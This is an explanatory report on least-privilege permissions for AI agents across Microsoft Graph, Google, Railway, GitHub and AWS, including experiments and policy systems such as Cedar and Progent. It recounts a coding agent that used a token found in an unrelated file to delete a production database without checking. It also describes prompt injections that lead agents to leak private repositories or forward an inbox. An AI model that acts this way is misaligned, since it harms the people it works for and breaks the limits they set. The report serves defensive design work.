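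Longo and colleagues measured how far each app departs from its peers, so their 13% doesn't estimate how many apps ask for too much. Li and colleagues got their 81% for Google by judging what each app needed. Longo and colleagues also inspected eight flagged apps by hand and report that six had permissions that seemed excessive or hard to justify, but their own notes support only four. Of the other four, two appropriately requested resource-specific permissions, one had permissions that fit its purpose, and one had asked for too little. The inspection covered only the apps' permissions, not their behavior. The cases still show that apps get organization-wide access for modest jobs, even though Microsoft 365 has narrower permissions for many of those jobs.

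### Two smallest grants for one task

An administrator who wants to do better than this has to choose the smallest of the possible grants, but Xu shows that there is often no single smallest one.

Xu treats a task as a set of operations. A grant's reach is the set of all operations it allows, and the grant is sufficient if its reach includes every operation in the task. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant has a reach that is only part of its own. In symbols, if *T* is the task and *A(F)* is the reach of grant *F*, then *F* is sufficient when *T* ⊆ *A(F)*, and *F* is smaller than *G* when *A(F)* ⊂ *A(G)*.

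Suppose an agent has to add an event to a calendar, and an imaginary service offers these permissions:

| Permission | Add events | Delete events | Read contacts | Change settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar editor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meeting planner | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Office manager | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Each permission is sufficient, but "Office manager" isn't minimal, because "Calendar editor" allows less. "Calendar editor" and "Meeting planner" are both minimal. Only "Calendar editor" allows the agent to delete events, and only "Meeting planner" allows it to read contacts, so neither allows everything the other does. Xu calls such grants incomparable. "Meeting planner" is the better choice for a user who fears losing appointments, and "Calendar editor" for one who fears leaking addresses.

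Microsoft's real permissions produce the same situation on a larger scale. To manage the records of an organization's registered applications on a user's behalf, an app can hold `Application.ReadWrite.All`. This permission reaches 243 endpoints (the separate addresses at which Graph accepts requests), and 153 of them change something. The app can instead combine `AppRegistration.Create` with `Directory.Read.All`. This combination is broader, reaching 297 endpoints, but it does less damage if something goes wrong because only 20 of them change anything.

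`AppRegistration.Create` is one of the permissions Microsoft added in 2026 to reduce over-privilege. For this task it created an additional minimal grant without making the old one any less minimal. An administrator now has a better choice for some purposes, and also has to make a choice. (For an agent with its own Entra identity, Microsoft has partly made it already by blocking `Application.ReadWrite.All`.)

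### How often this happens

Xu used Microsoft's and Google's published tables of the permissions that authorize each operation. The Google data covers 517 interfaces, including Gmail. For each operation in a task, Xu listed the permissions that would allow it. Xu then found every combination that covers the whole task with no unnecessary permissions, and compared how much access each combination grants.

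| Tasks | Number of tasks | Share with no single smallest grant |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, delegated, work accounts | 493 | 29.8% |
| Microsoft, application permissions | 450 | 30.7% |
| Microsoft, delegated, personal accounts | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google | 2,822 | 3.2% |

The weakest point of these figures is that Xu generated the tasks from the tables and did not observe any deployed agents. A Microsoft task is a set of 2 to 12 endpoints whose addresses begin the same way, and a Google task is all the operations on one type of object. Real errands don't follow these groupings. Drafting replies to an accountant takes a few mail operations, and organizing a trip may require mail, a calendar and a file. The percentages describe the two catalogues, and a deployed agent could meet the problem more or less often. Xu found no public record of agents' workloads that would settle this. The figure for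 personal accounts is also based on only 24 tasks.

Xu attributes Google's low rate to finer scopes within each service. That may be part of the reason, but a low rate doesn't by itself show that permissions are fine-grained. If a service had only one permission, which allowed everything, every task would have a single smallest grant. Similarly, the smallest Gmail grant for a task may be unique and still cover the entire mailbox. Xu ran the same check on 1,500 tasks from a public collection of other interfaces and found no ties, mostly because the collection's entries record how a program logs in, not how much it may do.

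Minimal grants for the same task can differ greatly in how many operations they reach. One minimal grant for editing a message in a Teams channel reaches 6 operations, and another reaches 265. Among the distinct sets of competing grants for delegated work accounts, the widest grant typically reached 3.6 times as many operations as the narrowest, and more than ten times as many in 27.5% of the sets. Google has fewer such cases, but some are extreme. An app can manage projects in Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, with a grant that reaches 248 operations or one that reaches 12,247.

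### Ratings and risk measures

Microsoft rates nearly every Graph permission from 1 to 4 by how privileged it is, but these ratings don't always distinguish broad permissions from narrow ones. For listing and creating the records of which apps may act for which users, one minimal grant is `Directory.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 355 endpoints, and another is `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 11. Microsoft rates both at level 4, so an administrator who looks only at the level would have no reason to prefer the narrower one. That permission's rating is defensible, because a program that can create these records can give other programs access to people's data.

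Microsoft's scale gives both grants the same level in 67.4% of all incomparable pairs for delegated work permissions and 74.4% for application permissions. Much of this is because the scale has only four levels. Even when one grant's reach lies entirely inside the other's, so that there is a correct ranking, the scale gives them the same level about 61% of the time.

Google publishes no such levels, so Xu applied a scale modeled on a benchmark of over-privileged agents. Depending on the version, the scale gave both permissions the same level in 90.7% to 98.7% of Google's incomparable pairs. The simplest version, which looks only at the type of web request, did about as badly on Microsoft's permissions, so the difference between the two companies' figures comes largely from the use of different scales.

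Counting operations doesn't settle the matter either. Xu scored each grant on four measures of risk: how many operations it reaches, how many of those change something, how many services it touches, and whether it includes administrative functions. Two of these measures put the grants in opposite orders for 28.7% of Google's incomparable pairs, and for 23.4% and 15.7% of Microsoft's in the two main modes. BigQuery, Google's database service, has a clear case. An app can read the details of a project with a scope that reaches 286 operations in 10 services or with a read-only scope that reaches 565 in 27. By Xu's count, 144 of the first scope's operations change something, against 61 for the second. (Xu inferred this from the type of request and the operation's name, which may be why a read-only scope appears to change anything.)

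Adding the right permissions could remove some of these ties. In the calendar example, a permission only for adding events would be smaller than both alternatives. A provider can always break a tie by creating a permission for exactly the operations that two grants share. Xu thinks this is realistic for between 41% and 67% of the pairs, where the choice is between a coarse permission over a small area and a fine one over a large area, and a permission in between would do. Many of the other pairs involve permissions that cover different services, so a provider would have to create odd permissions that span its own products. A new permission that doesn't match the shared operations only adds another candidate, as `AppRegistration.Create` did.

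Saltzer and Schroeder's principle refers to "the least set of privileges", as if there were always exactly one. Where there are several smallest sets, someone has to decide which risk matters more. Xu recommends that systems that compute a permission set for the user to approve, such as the research system MiniScope, also show the alternatives. This seems right for an administrator setting up an agent that will run for a year. A person who wants an errand done would probably just click through a choice between 243 endpoints and 297.

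### Letting a model choose

The agent itself could choose the grant, and Xu tested how well six frontier models from different companies do this. In the first experiment, each model saw a task and all its minimal grants and had to pick one. The 98 sets of grants came from both Microsoft and Google. When the models saw only the names of the permissions, they chose the grant with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time and the one with the most 20.6% of the time. When Xu also told them how many operations each grant allowed, they chose the narrowest grant 79.9% of the time. With this information, three of the models chose it almost every time, and the other three chose it between 53% and 77% of the time.

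A second experiment used 285 Microsoft tasks and mixed the minimal grants with larger ones, without marking which was which. Xu asked the models to choose the grant with the least additional authority. Over 1,708 decisions, they chose a minimal grant 99.0% of the time. They chose a grant that was smallest on all four risk measures 66.7% of the time.

The gap between these figures is partly unavoidable, because some tasks have no grant that is smallest on every measure. In the names-only version of the first experiment, only 63.3% of the decisions had such a grant. A better sign of poor judgment is that in 22.1% of the mixed decisions, the models picked a grant when another was at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Nearly all of these picks were minimal, so a test that checks only for minimality would have passed them. The models were also inconsistent when Xu repeated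 choices five times with some randomness switched on, giving the same answer every time in only 73.7% of cases.

The experiments used multiple-choice questions, whereas a working agent has to write its own request and may ask for too little or for a permission that doesn't exist. The results therefore show that models can recognize an unnecessarily large grant when a better one is listed, but not how often agents ask for too much.

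Xu simulated 23,448 sequences of Google operations to test whether agents that request permissions one step at a time accumulate more authority than they need. A program that took the narrowest minimal grant at each step ended up with a minimal grant for the whole sequence at least 98.8% of the time. Xu did not run this test on Microsoft's permissions, where ties are more common.

Xu's tables list operations but not the objects they apply to, so they also leave out Microsoft's most precise controls. A permission to read files counts the same whether it covers one contract or a whole company's archive. Xu argues that finer limits could only add incomparable permissions, so the overlap in the catalogue is at least as great as measured. That argument doesn't apply to the 29.8% figure, because a well-placed permission can also remove a tie. An administrator may also reduce the danger far more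 by confining an agent to one site than by choosing well between two grants that cover every site.

### The six questions

1. Action: mostly yes. Microsoft separates drafting mail from sending it, and creating user accounts from deleting them. Permission to draft still includes permission to delete messages.
2. Object: yes for a site, list, folder, file, team or chat, and for chosen mailboxes if the app runs without a signed-in user. No for one sender or one folder within a mailbox.
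3. Arguments: not through Graph permissions. An agent that may send mail can write anything to anyone. Work IQ's policy engine can examine a request's path and content, under rules that the organization sets.
4. Duration and number of uses: partly. Microsoft recommends privileges that expire with the job, but the Graph permissions themselves don't run out after a set number of calls.
5. Conditions: yes for organizations. An administrator can block all agent identities or allow only particular ones, and Work IQ can apply rules to each request. An individual user has little of this.
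6. Narrowing and passing on: in one case. An app with full control of a site can give another app read-only access to a single file there, if an administrator has already approved the second app for that kind of access. An agent with `Mail.Read` can't make a smaller mail permission out of it for a helper.

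## Railway and GitHub: tokens for developer platforms

Developers can also authorize software without a consent screen. Platforms that host code and servers let a user create a token on a settings page, choose what it covers, and paste it into a script or a file. Other programs on the same computer may then be able to read it, including a coding agent the user didn't mean to give it to. In April 2026 an agent used a token it had found this way to delete a small company's production database.

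### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, which hosts applications and databases. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

Crane was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in staging, the test copy of PocketOS's system, when it found a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a storage disk on Railway. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent Railway one request containing the token and the volume's identifier, and Railway deleted the volume and its backups without asking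 for confirmation. The volume held the production database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April 2026. Crane, writing on a Saturday, says it happened "yesterday afternoon", and that Railway had advertised its server for AI agents the day before the deletion, on 23 April. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as Friday, 25 April, but 25 April was a Saturday.

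When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. A model's later explanation isn't a reliable record of why it acted, though this one fits the events. The agent also said it had broken a rule against destructive commands, but the rule it quoted was about git, a program for tracking changes to code, and didn't mention storage volumes. A better rule might have helped, but only Railway could have refused the request.

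On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

### Was there a narrower token?

Crane blames Railway's permissions more than the agent. He says tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that every token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Railway's head of solutions, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the widest access possible. He concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest path led to a token with too much access.

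Railway's *Public API* lists four kinds of credential:

| Credential | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user may do, in all the user's workspaces |
| Workspace token | All the projects in one workspace, usually a company or team |
| Project token | One environment of one project, such as staging |
| OAuth token | Whatever the user approves on a consent screen |

Crane is wrong about environments, because a Railway project token works in only one environment. A reply to a forum user, pascal, indicates that Railway's API accepted project tokens well before the incident. If the agent had found a project token for staging, Railway should have rejected its request to delete a production volume.

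However, PocketOS wanted the token for managing domains, and the domains its customers visit presumably belong to production. A project token for production would probably have allowed the deletion too, since project tokens can create, update and delete volumes, according to the Railway user 0xsikipon in *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes*. Crane is therefore right about operations, at least for the three kinds of token that users create on Railway's settings pages, because none of them allows domain changes while forbidding volume deletion.

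OAuth comes closer because its permissions follow Railway's user roles. According to Railway's *Scopes & User Consent*, the scope `workspace:member` gives an app the powers of an ordinary member in the workspaces the user selects. Railway's *Workspaces* shows that members can change a service's settings but cannot delete services, volumes or projects. The scope `project:member` covers only selected projects, and according to Railway's *Project Members*, editors can likewise change settings but cannot take destructive actions. An OAuth token with member access should therefore have let PocketOS manage its domains and stopped the agent from deleting the volume. This assumes that web domains, which have no separate row in the table of roles, count as service settings, and that the roles were the same in April as later in the year.

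Railway (2026) had launched its OAuth login in January, so PocketOS could have used it. But Railway designed OAuth for companies that build apps for other Railway users. To get a token for a small script, PocketOS would have had to register an app and send someone through a consent screen. An account token can do only what its owner may do, so it would have been simpler to invite a second user with the member role and create an account token as that user. Someone who wanted a token for domains was unlikely to think of either method, so Abdelwahab's remark that "the right scope existed" is generous to Railway.

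Member access also allows far more than domain management requires. Members can read logs, change the variables that hold passwords, and deploy new code. An agent with this access could deploy a program that empties the database without deleting the volume.

Railway's narrower tokens can't do some ordinary jobs, which pushes users towards broader ones. 0xsikipon complains that a project token can delete a volume but can't rename it. In *Project-token permission for service instance configuration mutations*, outbreakca asked which token could change a service's configuration. An experienced forum member answered that project tokens couldn't and that the narrowest alternative was a workspace token. Railway's support bot gave similar advice in *My manus ai cannot use my railway token to config* to veveeavatar, who had tried to connect an AI agent with a project token. The bot recommended an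 account token and told the user to select "No workspace" for full access.

### Recovery and later changes

Railway did recover the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a 27 April post in which Crane said Railway's chief executive had told him so. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps off-site copies of all customer data in case of disaster, and that the deletion had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. Crane couldn't have known this, because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

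Users who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced on 1 May that API deletions would now wait 48 hours too. Railway also began delaying the deletion of backups.

Railway's token permissions have changed much less. In November 2026, Railway let workspace administrators see and revoke all of their workspace's tokens (*Changelog #0315*). Previously, only a token's creator could do this. The change helps companies find forgotten tokens, but the tokens are as broad as before. In August 2026, a user named dimau, who feared that an agent might delete production data, asked for a read-only token (*Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*). The accepted answer was that Railway has none, and that the user should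 instruct the agent to ask before doing anything destructive. Railway's OAuth does have read-only scopes, so an outside app can get safer permissions than a user can give a script.

Railway's server for AI agents avoids part of the problem, because the user logs in through a browser and picks the projects the agent may reach. The agent gets a short-lived token, so no long-lived token has to be stored in a file. An agent can still misuse the tools it is supposed to have, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

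Other platforms have shown that finer tokens are practical. Cloudflare (2026), which runs network and security services for websites, has a permission for logging users out that doesn't include broader power to change an organization's settings. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, has addressed the confusion that Abdelwahab describes by offering presets such as "Read-Only", each with a summary of what the token can do (*Fine-Grained Token Presets*, 2026). *Introducing fine-grained access tokens for ngrok* (Ren, 2026) announced scoped tokens for ngrok's API and its server for AI agents. ngrok is a service that connects private software to the internet.

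### GitHub's fine-grained tokens

Railway itself relies on narrow tokens from GitHub, where developers store code in separate repositories. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker broke out of the isolation on Railway's build servers on 20 October 2026, stole a credential and used it to read the records of some other builds. Such records contain a GitHub token that Railway uses to fetch the customer's code. Because this token is read-only and covers a single repository, someone who stole it could copy that repository but couldn't change it or open another one.

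Railway had also intended the stolen build credential to be narrow, for use only in completing builds, but an internal scheduling system accepted it as a trusted client and gave the attacker the records. A narrow credential offers little protection if even one system that accepts it doesn't check what it is for.

GitHub's older "classic" tokens are about as coarse as Railway's. Their usual scope for private code, `repo`, covers every repository the user can access. A fine-grained token lets the user pick particular repositories, set an access level for each kind of data, and choose an expiry date. The kinds of data include code, issues (bug reports and other discussions), pull requests (proposed changes) and repository administration, and most can be set to no access, read, or read and write.

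An agent that reads a bug report, fixes the code and proposes the fix for review would need these permissions on one repository:

| Permission | Level | Why the agent needs it | What else it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Read | GitHub requires it | Seeing general information about the repository |
| Issues | Read | To read the bug report | Reading all the other issues |
| Contents | Read and write | To download the code and upload a fix | Changing or deleting any ordinary file, deleting branches, publishing releases |
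| Pull requests | Read and write | To propose the fix | Editing or closing other people's proposals |

This grant fits the task much more closely than anything Railway offers. The agent can't delete the repository, which requires administration access, or edit the files that define GitHub's automated jobs, which requires a separate permission. But write access to contents covers the whole repository, so the token can't confine the agent to one folder or to a new branch (a separate line of work on the code). It also lets the agent merge its own proposal into the main version without waiting for a review.

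The repository's owner can prevent that with a branch rule, which makes GitHub reject changes to the main branch until another person has approved them. The rule applies whichever token the agent uses, unless the owner has exempted the user who created the token. Together, the token and the rule give the agent roughly the authority it needs. But if the repository automatically tests every new branch, and those tests run with stored passwords, the agent can write code that reads the passwords even though its token gives it no access to them.

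In 2025 researchers demonstrated that text planted in a public repository could lead an agent with access to both public and private repositories to publish private data. Limiting the agent's token to the public repository prevents this, because the agent then has no private code to leak. A token that covers both kinds of repository creates the same problem as letting an agent both read and send mail. A user who wants help with both should give the agent one token at a time, in separate sessions, so that it has nothing from the private repository in its memory when it works on the public one.

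### Undo instead of narrower permissions

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane demanded that services require a confirmation an agent can't complete alone, such as a text message to the owner. Railway instead chose to make deletion reversible by delaying it. Companies run many scripts that legitimately delete things at night with nobody watching, and a confirmation step would break them. A delay lets the scripts keep working and also avoids the reflexive approvals that South warned about.

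A delay helps when permissions can't express what the user wants. An agent that cleans up old test disks needs permission to delete disks, and no token can restrict it to the ones the company won't miss. With 48 hours to undo a mistake, the user doesn't have to specify in advance which disks to keep. Abdelwahab describes the general aim as making destructive actions slow and recovery fast.

The PocketOS case was well suited to this remedy, because Crane noticed the loss and contacted Railway within ten minutes. If an agent deletes an archive that nobody opens until the end of the quarter, 48 hours is too short. The delay must also apply to every way of deleting something. Railway's website already delayed deletions before April, but the API did not, so the agent bypassed the delay unintentionally by using the API. If an agent can cancel the undo or permanently delete the data afterward, the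 undo protects only against mistakes the agent makes once.

Many kinds of damage don't involve the delete function. If an agent connects to a company's database and erases the customer records, the volume stays in place, so Railway has no deletion to reverse and the company needs a recent backup. Nobody can undo a leak either. In the October attack, the intruder obtained and decrypted variables from up to 1.85% of Railway's workspaces, about 100,000 of them. Variables often hold passwords and access keys. Railway could cancel its own tokens, but not its customers' passwords for other companies' services.

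On GitHub, too, a developer can usually reverse a bad change, because Git keeps earlier versions of the code, but can't recall private code that an agent has published. Undo is therefore a reasonable substitute for permissions that separate changing data from deleting it, as long as it works for every way an agent can do either. It doesn't replace limits on what data an agent may read or where it may send that data.

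### The six questions

The task here is to restart a test server without touching production. On Railway, the best ordinary way to grant access for this is a project token for the test environment, the type of token Railway recommends for deployments.

1. Action: mostly no on Railway. A project token has no setting that allows restarting a server but forbids deleting its volume. OAuth roles separate changing from deleting, but not restarting from other changes. GitHub separates reading from writing for each kind of data.
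2. Object: yes for the test environment, so the token keeps the agent away from production if the company has put the two in separate environments. It can't single out one of several servers in the same environment. GitHub tokens can cover one repository, but not one folder or branch.
3. Arguments: no. This hardly matters for a restart. On GitHub, an agent that may write code can write any code, and only a branch rule keeps it out of the main version.
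4. Duration and number of uses: partly. Railway's OAuth access tokens expire after an hour, according to Railway, although an app can also get a refresh token. The token that the PocketOS agent found was long-lived. GitHub's fine-grained tokens can have an expiry date. Neither company lets a user create a token for a single restart or a single change.
5. Conditions: few. Railway's tokens have no setting such as "only if the server has stopped responding". GitHub's branch rules can require another person's approval before a change reaches the main version. Cloud policies can contain many more conditions.
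6. Narrowing and passing on: in some cases. Railway's website runs on the same API that agents use, so an agent with an account token could probably create a project token for the test environment and give it to a helper. An agent that holds only the project token can't narrow it to one server. On GitHub, a registered app can issue itself short-lived tokens for fewer repositories and permissions than it holds, but a user's fine-grained token can't produce a weaker one.

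## Amazon Web Services: a policy language for single actions

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out servers, databases and storage. Its customers control access with policies, rules that AWS checks on every request. A policy can allow a single action on a single server, so AWS can limit an agent to the test-server errand, which Railway's tokens can't do. But someone has to write that policy, and cloud customers mostly grant far more access than anyone uses.

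### One action on one server

AWS's permission system is called Identity and Access Management (IAM). Each statement in an IAM policy has an effect (allow or deny), one or more actions, the resources they apply to and, optionally, conditions. This policy lets an agent restart one test server until 18:00 UTC on 7 December 2026:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
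    "Action": "ec2:RebootInstances",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:eu-west-2:111122223333:instance/i-0123456789abcdef0",
    "Condition": {
      "DateLessThan": {"aws:CurrentTime": "2026-12-07T18:00:00Z"}
    }
  }]
}
```

EC2 is the AWS service that rents out servers, and the resource line gives the region, the customer's account number and the server's identifier. AWS refuses any call that no policy allows, so the agent can't restart the production server or delete anything. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data could not have done so using a credential with only this policy, because deleting a disk is a separate action, `ec2:DeleteVolume`.

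The policy's author could also allow restarts on every server tagged as a test server. That saves work when the company adds servers, but an agent that can edit tags could tag a production server as a test server and restart it.

Policies can't restrict some AWS actions as narrowly. To check that the server has come back, the agent would probably call `ec2:DescribeInstances`, which a policy can't limit to one server. The agent would therefore see details of the production servers too, although it couldn't change them.

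When several policies apply to a call, AWS adds together the permissions attached to the caller and to the resource, according to its *Policy evaluation logic*. An explicit deny overrides any allow. A company can also put a permissions boundary on a role, which limits what the role can do even if someone later attaches a broader policy.

### Less authority for each run

An agent on AWS usually works through a role, a set of permissions that a program takes on temporarily. The program calls `AssumeRole` and receives credentials that expire. If it attaches a session policy to the request, the credentials allow only the calls that both the role and the session policy allow.

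AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* gives an example with a storage area called `productionapp`. The role can list, read, write and delete the files there. The session policy allows only listing, reading and writing, so the session can't delete them. If the session policy also allowed something the role doesn't, such as starting new servers, the session still couldn't do it.

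An agent can therefore use one role for many jobs, with a narrower set of permissions for each. AWS recommends that developers who control an agent's code request a new session for every tool the agent uses, with only the permissions that tool requires. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends that these sessions last 15 to 60 minutes.

AWS bases a session's permissions only on the role and the session policy, not on the permissions the caller held before. If the model can run commands with the credentials used to assume the role, it can request another session without a session policy and get everything the role allows. The program around the model should therefore request the session and give the model's tools only the narrowed credentials.

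People who use a ready-made coding assistant can choose its role but can't change its code, so they can't add this step. AWS suggests that their employers create separate, narrower roles for agents. Many developers instead let the assistant use their own administrator role, which is broad because their employer trusts them to recognize a production database.

### What AWS offers for agents

When an agent uses a developer's role, AWS can't ordinarily tell whether the agent or the developer made a call. *Understanding IAM for Managed AWS MCP Servers* (March 2026) describes two conditions that AWS has added to help. If a call comes through one of the Model Context Protocol servers that AWS runs for agents, AWS sets `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` to true and puts the server's name in `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP`. A policy can then let a developer delete stored files but deny the same deletion when it comes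 through the agent's server. This is useful because one of these servers, according to AWS, gives agents access to more than 15,000 AWS operations.

The agent can get around the rule without trying to. Coding assistants can usually run terminal commands, and a deletion sent from the terminal goes straight to AWS without the marker, so the deny rule doesn't apply. AWS acknowledges this gap. Removing the delete permission from the role blocks both routes, but it also prevents the developer from using that role to delete files.

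AWS announced more controls for agents on 1 December 2026, mostly as previews. IAM for agents will give every agent its own identity and credentials. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) notes that AWS hasn't yet explained how these identities will relate to existing roles. Bedrock Gateway stops requests to AI models once a user, group or role has spent a set dollar amount. Ordinary IAM policies can't keep a running total of spending. However, the gateway counts only model costs, so an agent could still do expensive damage elsewhere.

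Another preview, AWS Greenlight, lets a company write rules for its agents in plain language. Greenlight converts them into formal rules and blocks tool calls that violate them (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). AWS argues that a mathematical proof covers every situation, whereas tests cover only the ones someone thought to try (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). Greenlight also looks for combinations of access that could allow an unintended action (Millward, 2026, *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*). Permission to both read and send mail is one such combination.

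### How much granted access goes unused

Microsoft has published the best-known measurements of unused cloud permissions. The series includes the *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021), a second edition announced on 28 March 2023 in *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks report now published*, and the *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* (2024). Redmondmag reported the 2023 edition's main result in *Microsoft Suggests Tracking Cloud Permissions in 2023 Report* (2023).

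| Edition | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Risk assessments at over 150 organizations | More than 90% of identities used under 5% of the permissions granted to them |
| 2023 | Over 500 risk assessments, covering AWS, Azure and Google Cloud | 1% of permissions used |
| 2024 | 209 million identities found in customers' clouds in 2023 | 2% of permissions used |

An identity here can be a person or a program. The 2021 figure counts identities and the later ones count permissions, so the table doesn't show whether the problem got better or worse. Microsoft also had a commercial interest, because it sold a product for finding excess permissions and used that product to collect the 2024 data. An unused permission may also still be necessary. For example, a company may need permission to restore a backup only once in five years. But such cases explain at most a small part of a gap this large.

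These figures are from before agents were common, and newer ones are scarce. *Least-privilege access* (Rijo, 2026) still cited Microsoft's "under 5%" in November 2026.

AWS's own list of common mistakes explains much of the excess permissions. Developers give an agent `s3:*` (every action in the storage service) because it is convenient. When AWS refuses a call, developers add the missing permission without asking whether the agent should have made the call, and they never remove it. Ready-made policies can be just as broad. IAMTrail's *AgentRegistryFullAccess* (2026) examines one that AWS published in November 2026. The policy allows every action in AWS's agent registry, including any that AWS adds later, and lets the holder read any password or key in the account's secret store.

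Even a careful policy writer may not know which permissions to grant. *The Myth of Least Privilege (or why we love equivalence classes)* (2006) gives the example of a word processor. The policy writer can't predict which files the user will open, so the policy has to allow all of them. The same problem applies to most of an agent's tools.

### Policies from past activity

A company can avoid some of this guesswork with AWS's IAM Access Analyzer, which reads the logs of a role's past calls and writes a policy that allows the actions the role used. This suits a program that does the same thing every night. After a few weeks, the log probably shows nearly every action the program needs, and the company can remove its other permissions.

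An agent's log covers only past tasks, so a policy based on it may not fit the next one. Suppose an agent restarts a test server on Monday, copies a database on Tuesday and deletes old disks on Wednesday. A policy based on those three days would let the agent delete disks even when its task is only to restart a server, and would block a Thursday task that needs a fourth action. The log also doesn't show which calls the user wanted and which a prompt injection caused, so the policy could end up allowing the calls made in a successful attack.

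The log may also be incomplete, because AWS classes agents' calls through its managed servers as data events, which its logging service records only if the customer has turned on data event logging. Access Analyzer is therefore better at finding permissions that nobody has used for months than at working out what an agent should have today.

### Can a computer find the least set?

Xu cites a 2003 article by the computer scientist Fred Schneider, *Least Privilege and More*, for the argument that the least set of privileges is not computable in general. A standard argument shows why such a result holds. A program that runs another program, *P*, and then deletes a file needs permission to delete only if *P* finishes. A tool that could find the least set of permissions for every program could therefore determine whether any given program finishes. *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability* (2022)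 explains that no such tool can exist for programs in general-purpose languages such as C.

This rules out a perfect tool for all programs, but a tool could still find the exact answer for many programs and allow slightly more than necessary for the rest. When a task is a fixed list of operations, as in Xu's study, a computer can list all the smallest grants. Checking one proposed call against a written policy is even easier.

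The practical obstacle for agents is missing information about which tools they will need. An agent chooses its tools as it works, so even a perfect analysis of its code would usually show that it might need all of them.

### Coarse scopes with a policy behind them

Some engineers conclude that scopes should stay few and coarse, and that a separate policy should decide each call. Microsoft's Work IQ follows this approach. A user approves a scope before the work starts, when nobody knows the details, whereas a policy check is based on the actual call, including its amount or recipient. A company can also change a policy without asking every user to consent again, and the service doesn't need thousands of scopes that nobody can remember.

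Cedar, an open-source language that AWS created, is designed for such policies. A bank or payment service that used Cedar could write the electricity errand like this, with amounts in pence:

```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"bill-helper",
  action == Action::"pay",
  resource == Account::"household"
) when {
  context.payee == "electricity-company" &&
  context.amount < 12000
};
```

Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a `forbid` rule overrides a `permit` rule. The language is simple enough for software to check a set of rules for conflicts and for rules that never have any effect.

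*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that uses Cedar. A proxy, never the agent, holds the broad credential. The proxy checks each call against the policy and can remove records or fields from the reply before the agent sees them. The data owner sets the maximum access, and the agent's builder can only reduce it.

The researchers ran agents on imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work and support requests. They counted a trial as a failure if protected data reached the agent or its answer, or if the agent made a forbidden change. In the main comparison, failures fell from 57.6% of trials to 0.2%. The share of requests the agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, but some of the lost work had broken the rules. The share of trials with useful work and no violation rose by about 22 percentage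 points.

The proxy couldn't stop agents from inferring protected values. In four answers, the agent gave an exact protected value that it had never received but had pieced together from other information. The researchers didn't test the system on live services, and they work for Redpanda Data, which runs a fuller version of it.

### Progent: a policy that changes during the task

Cedar rules usually stay the same from one task to the next. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing policy languages don't suit agents, whose needs change as they work. In the Progent system, a language model writes a policy for each task and revises it during the task. Ordinary code then checks every tool call, including its arguments, against the policy.

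In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email, by sender and subject.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding tools to read mail, look up the account and post to Slack.
3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", and the model limits posts to that recipient.
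4. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The policy doesn't allow sending email, so Progent blocks the call.

Before a revision takes effect, a solver (a program that settles logical questions) checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one didn't. If so, as in step 2, the revision needs approval. Otherwise, Progent applies it automatically. Even if a hidden instruction led the model to propose permission to send email, the solver would still flag the proposal.

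In the latest version of the paper, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark with malicious instructions planted in banking, travel, Slack and office data. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent.

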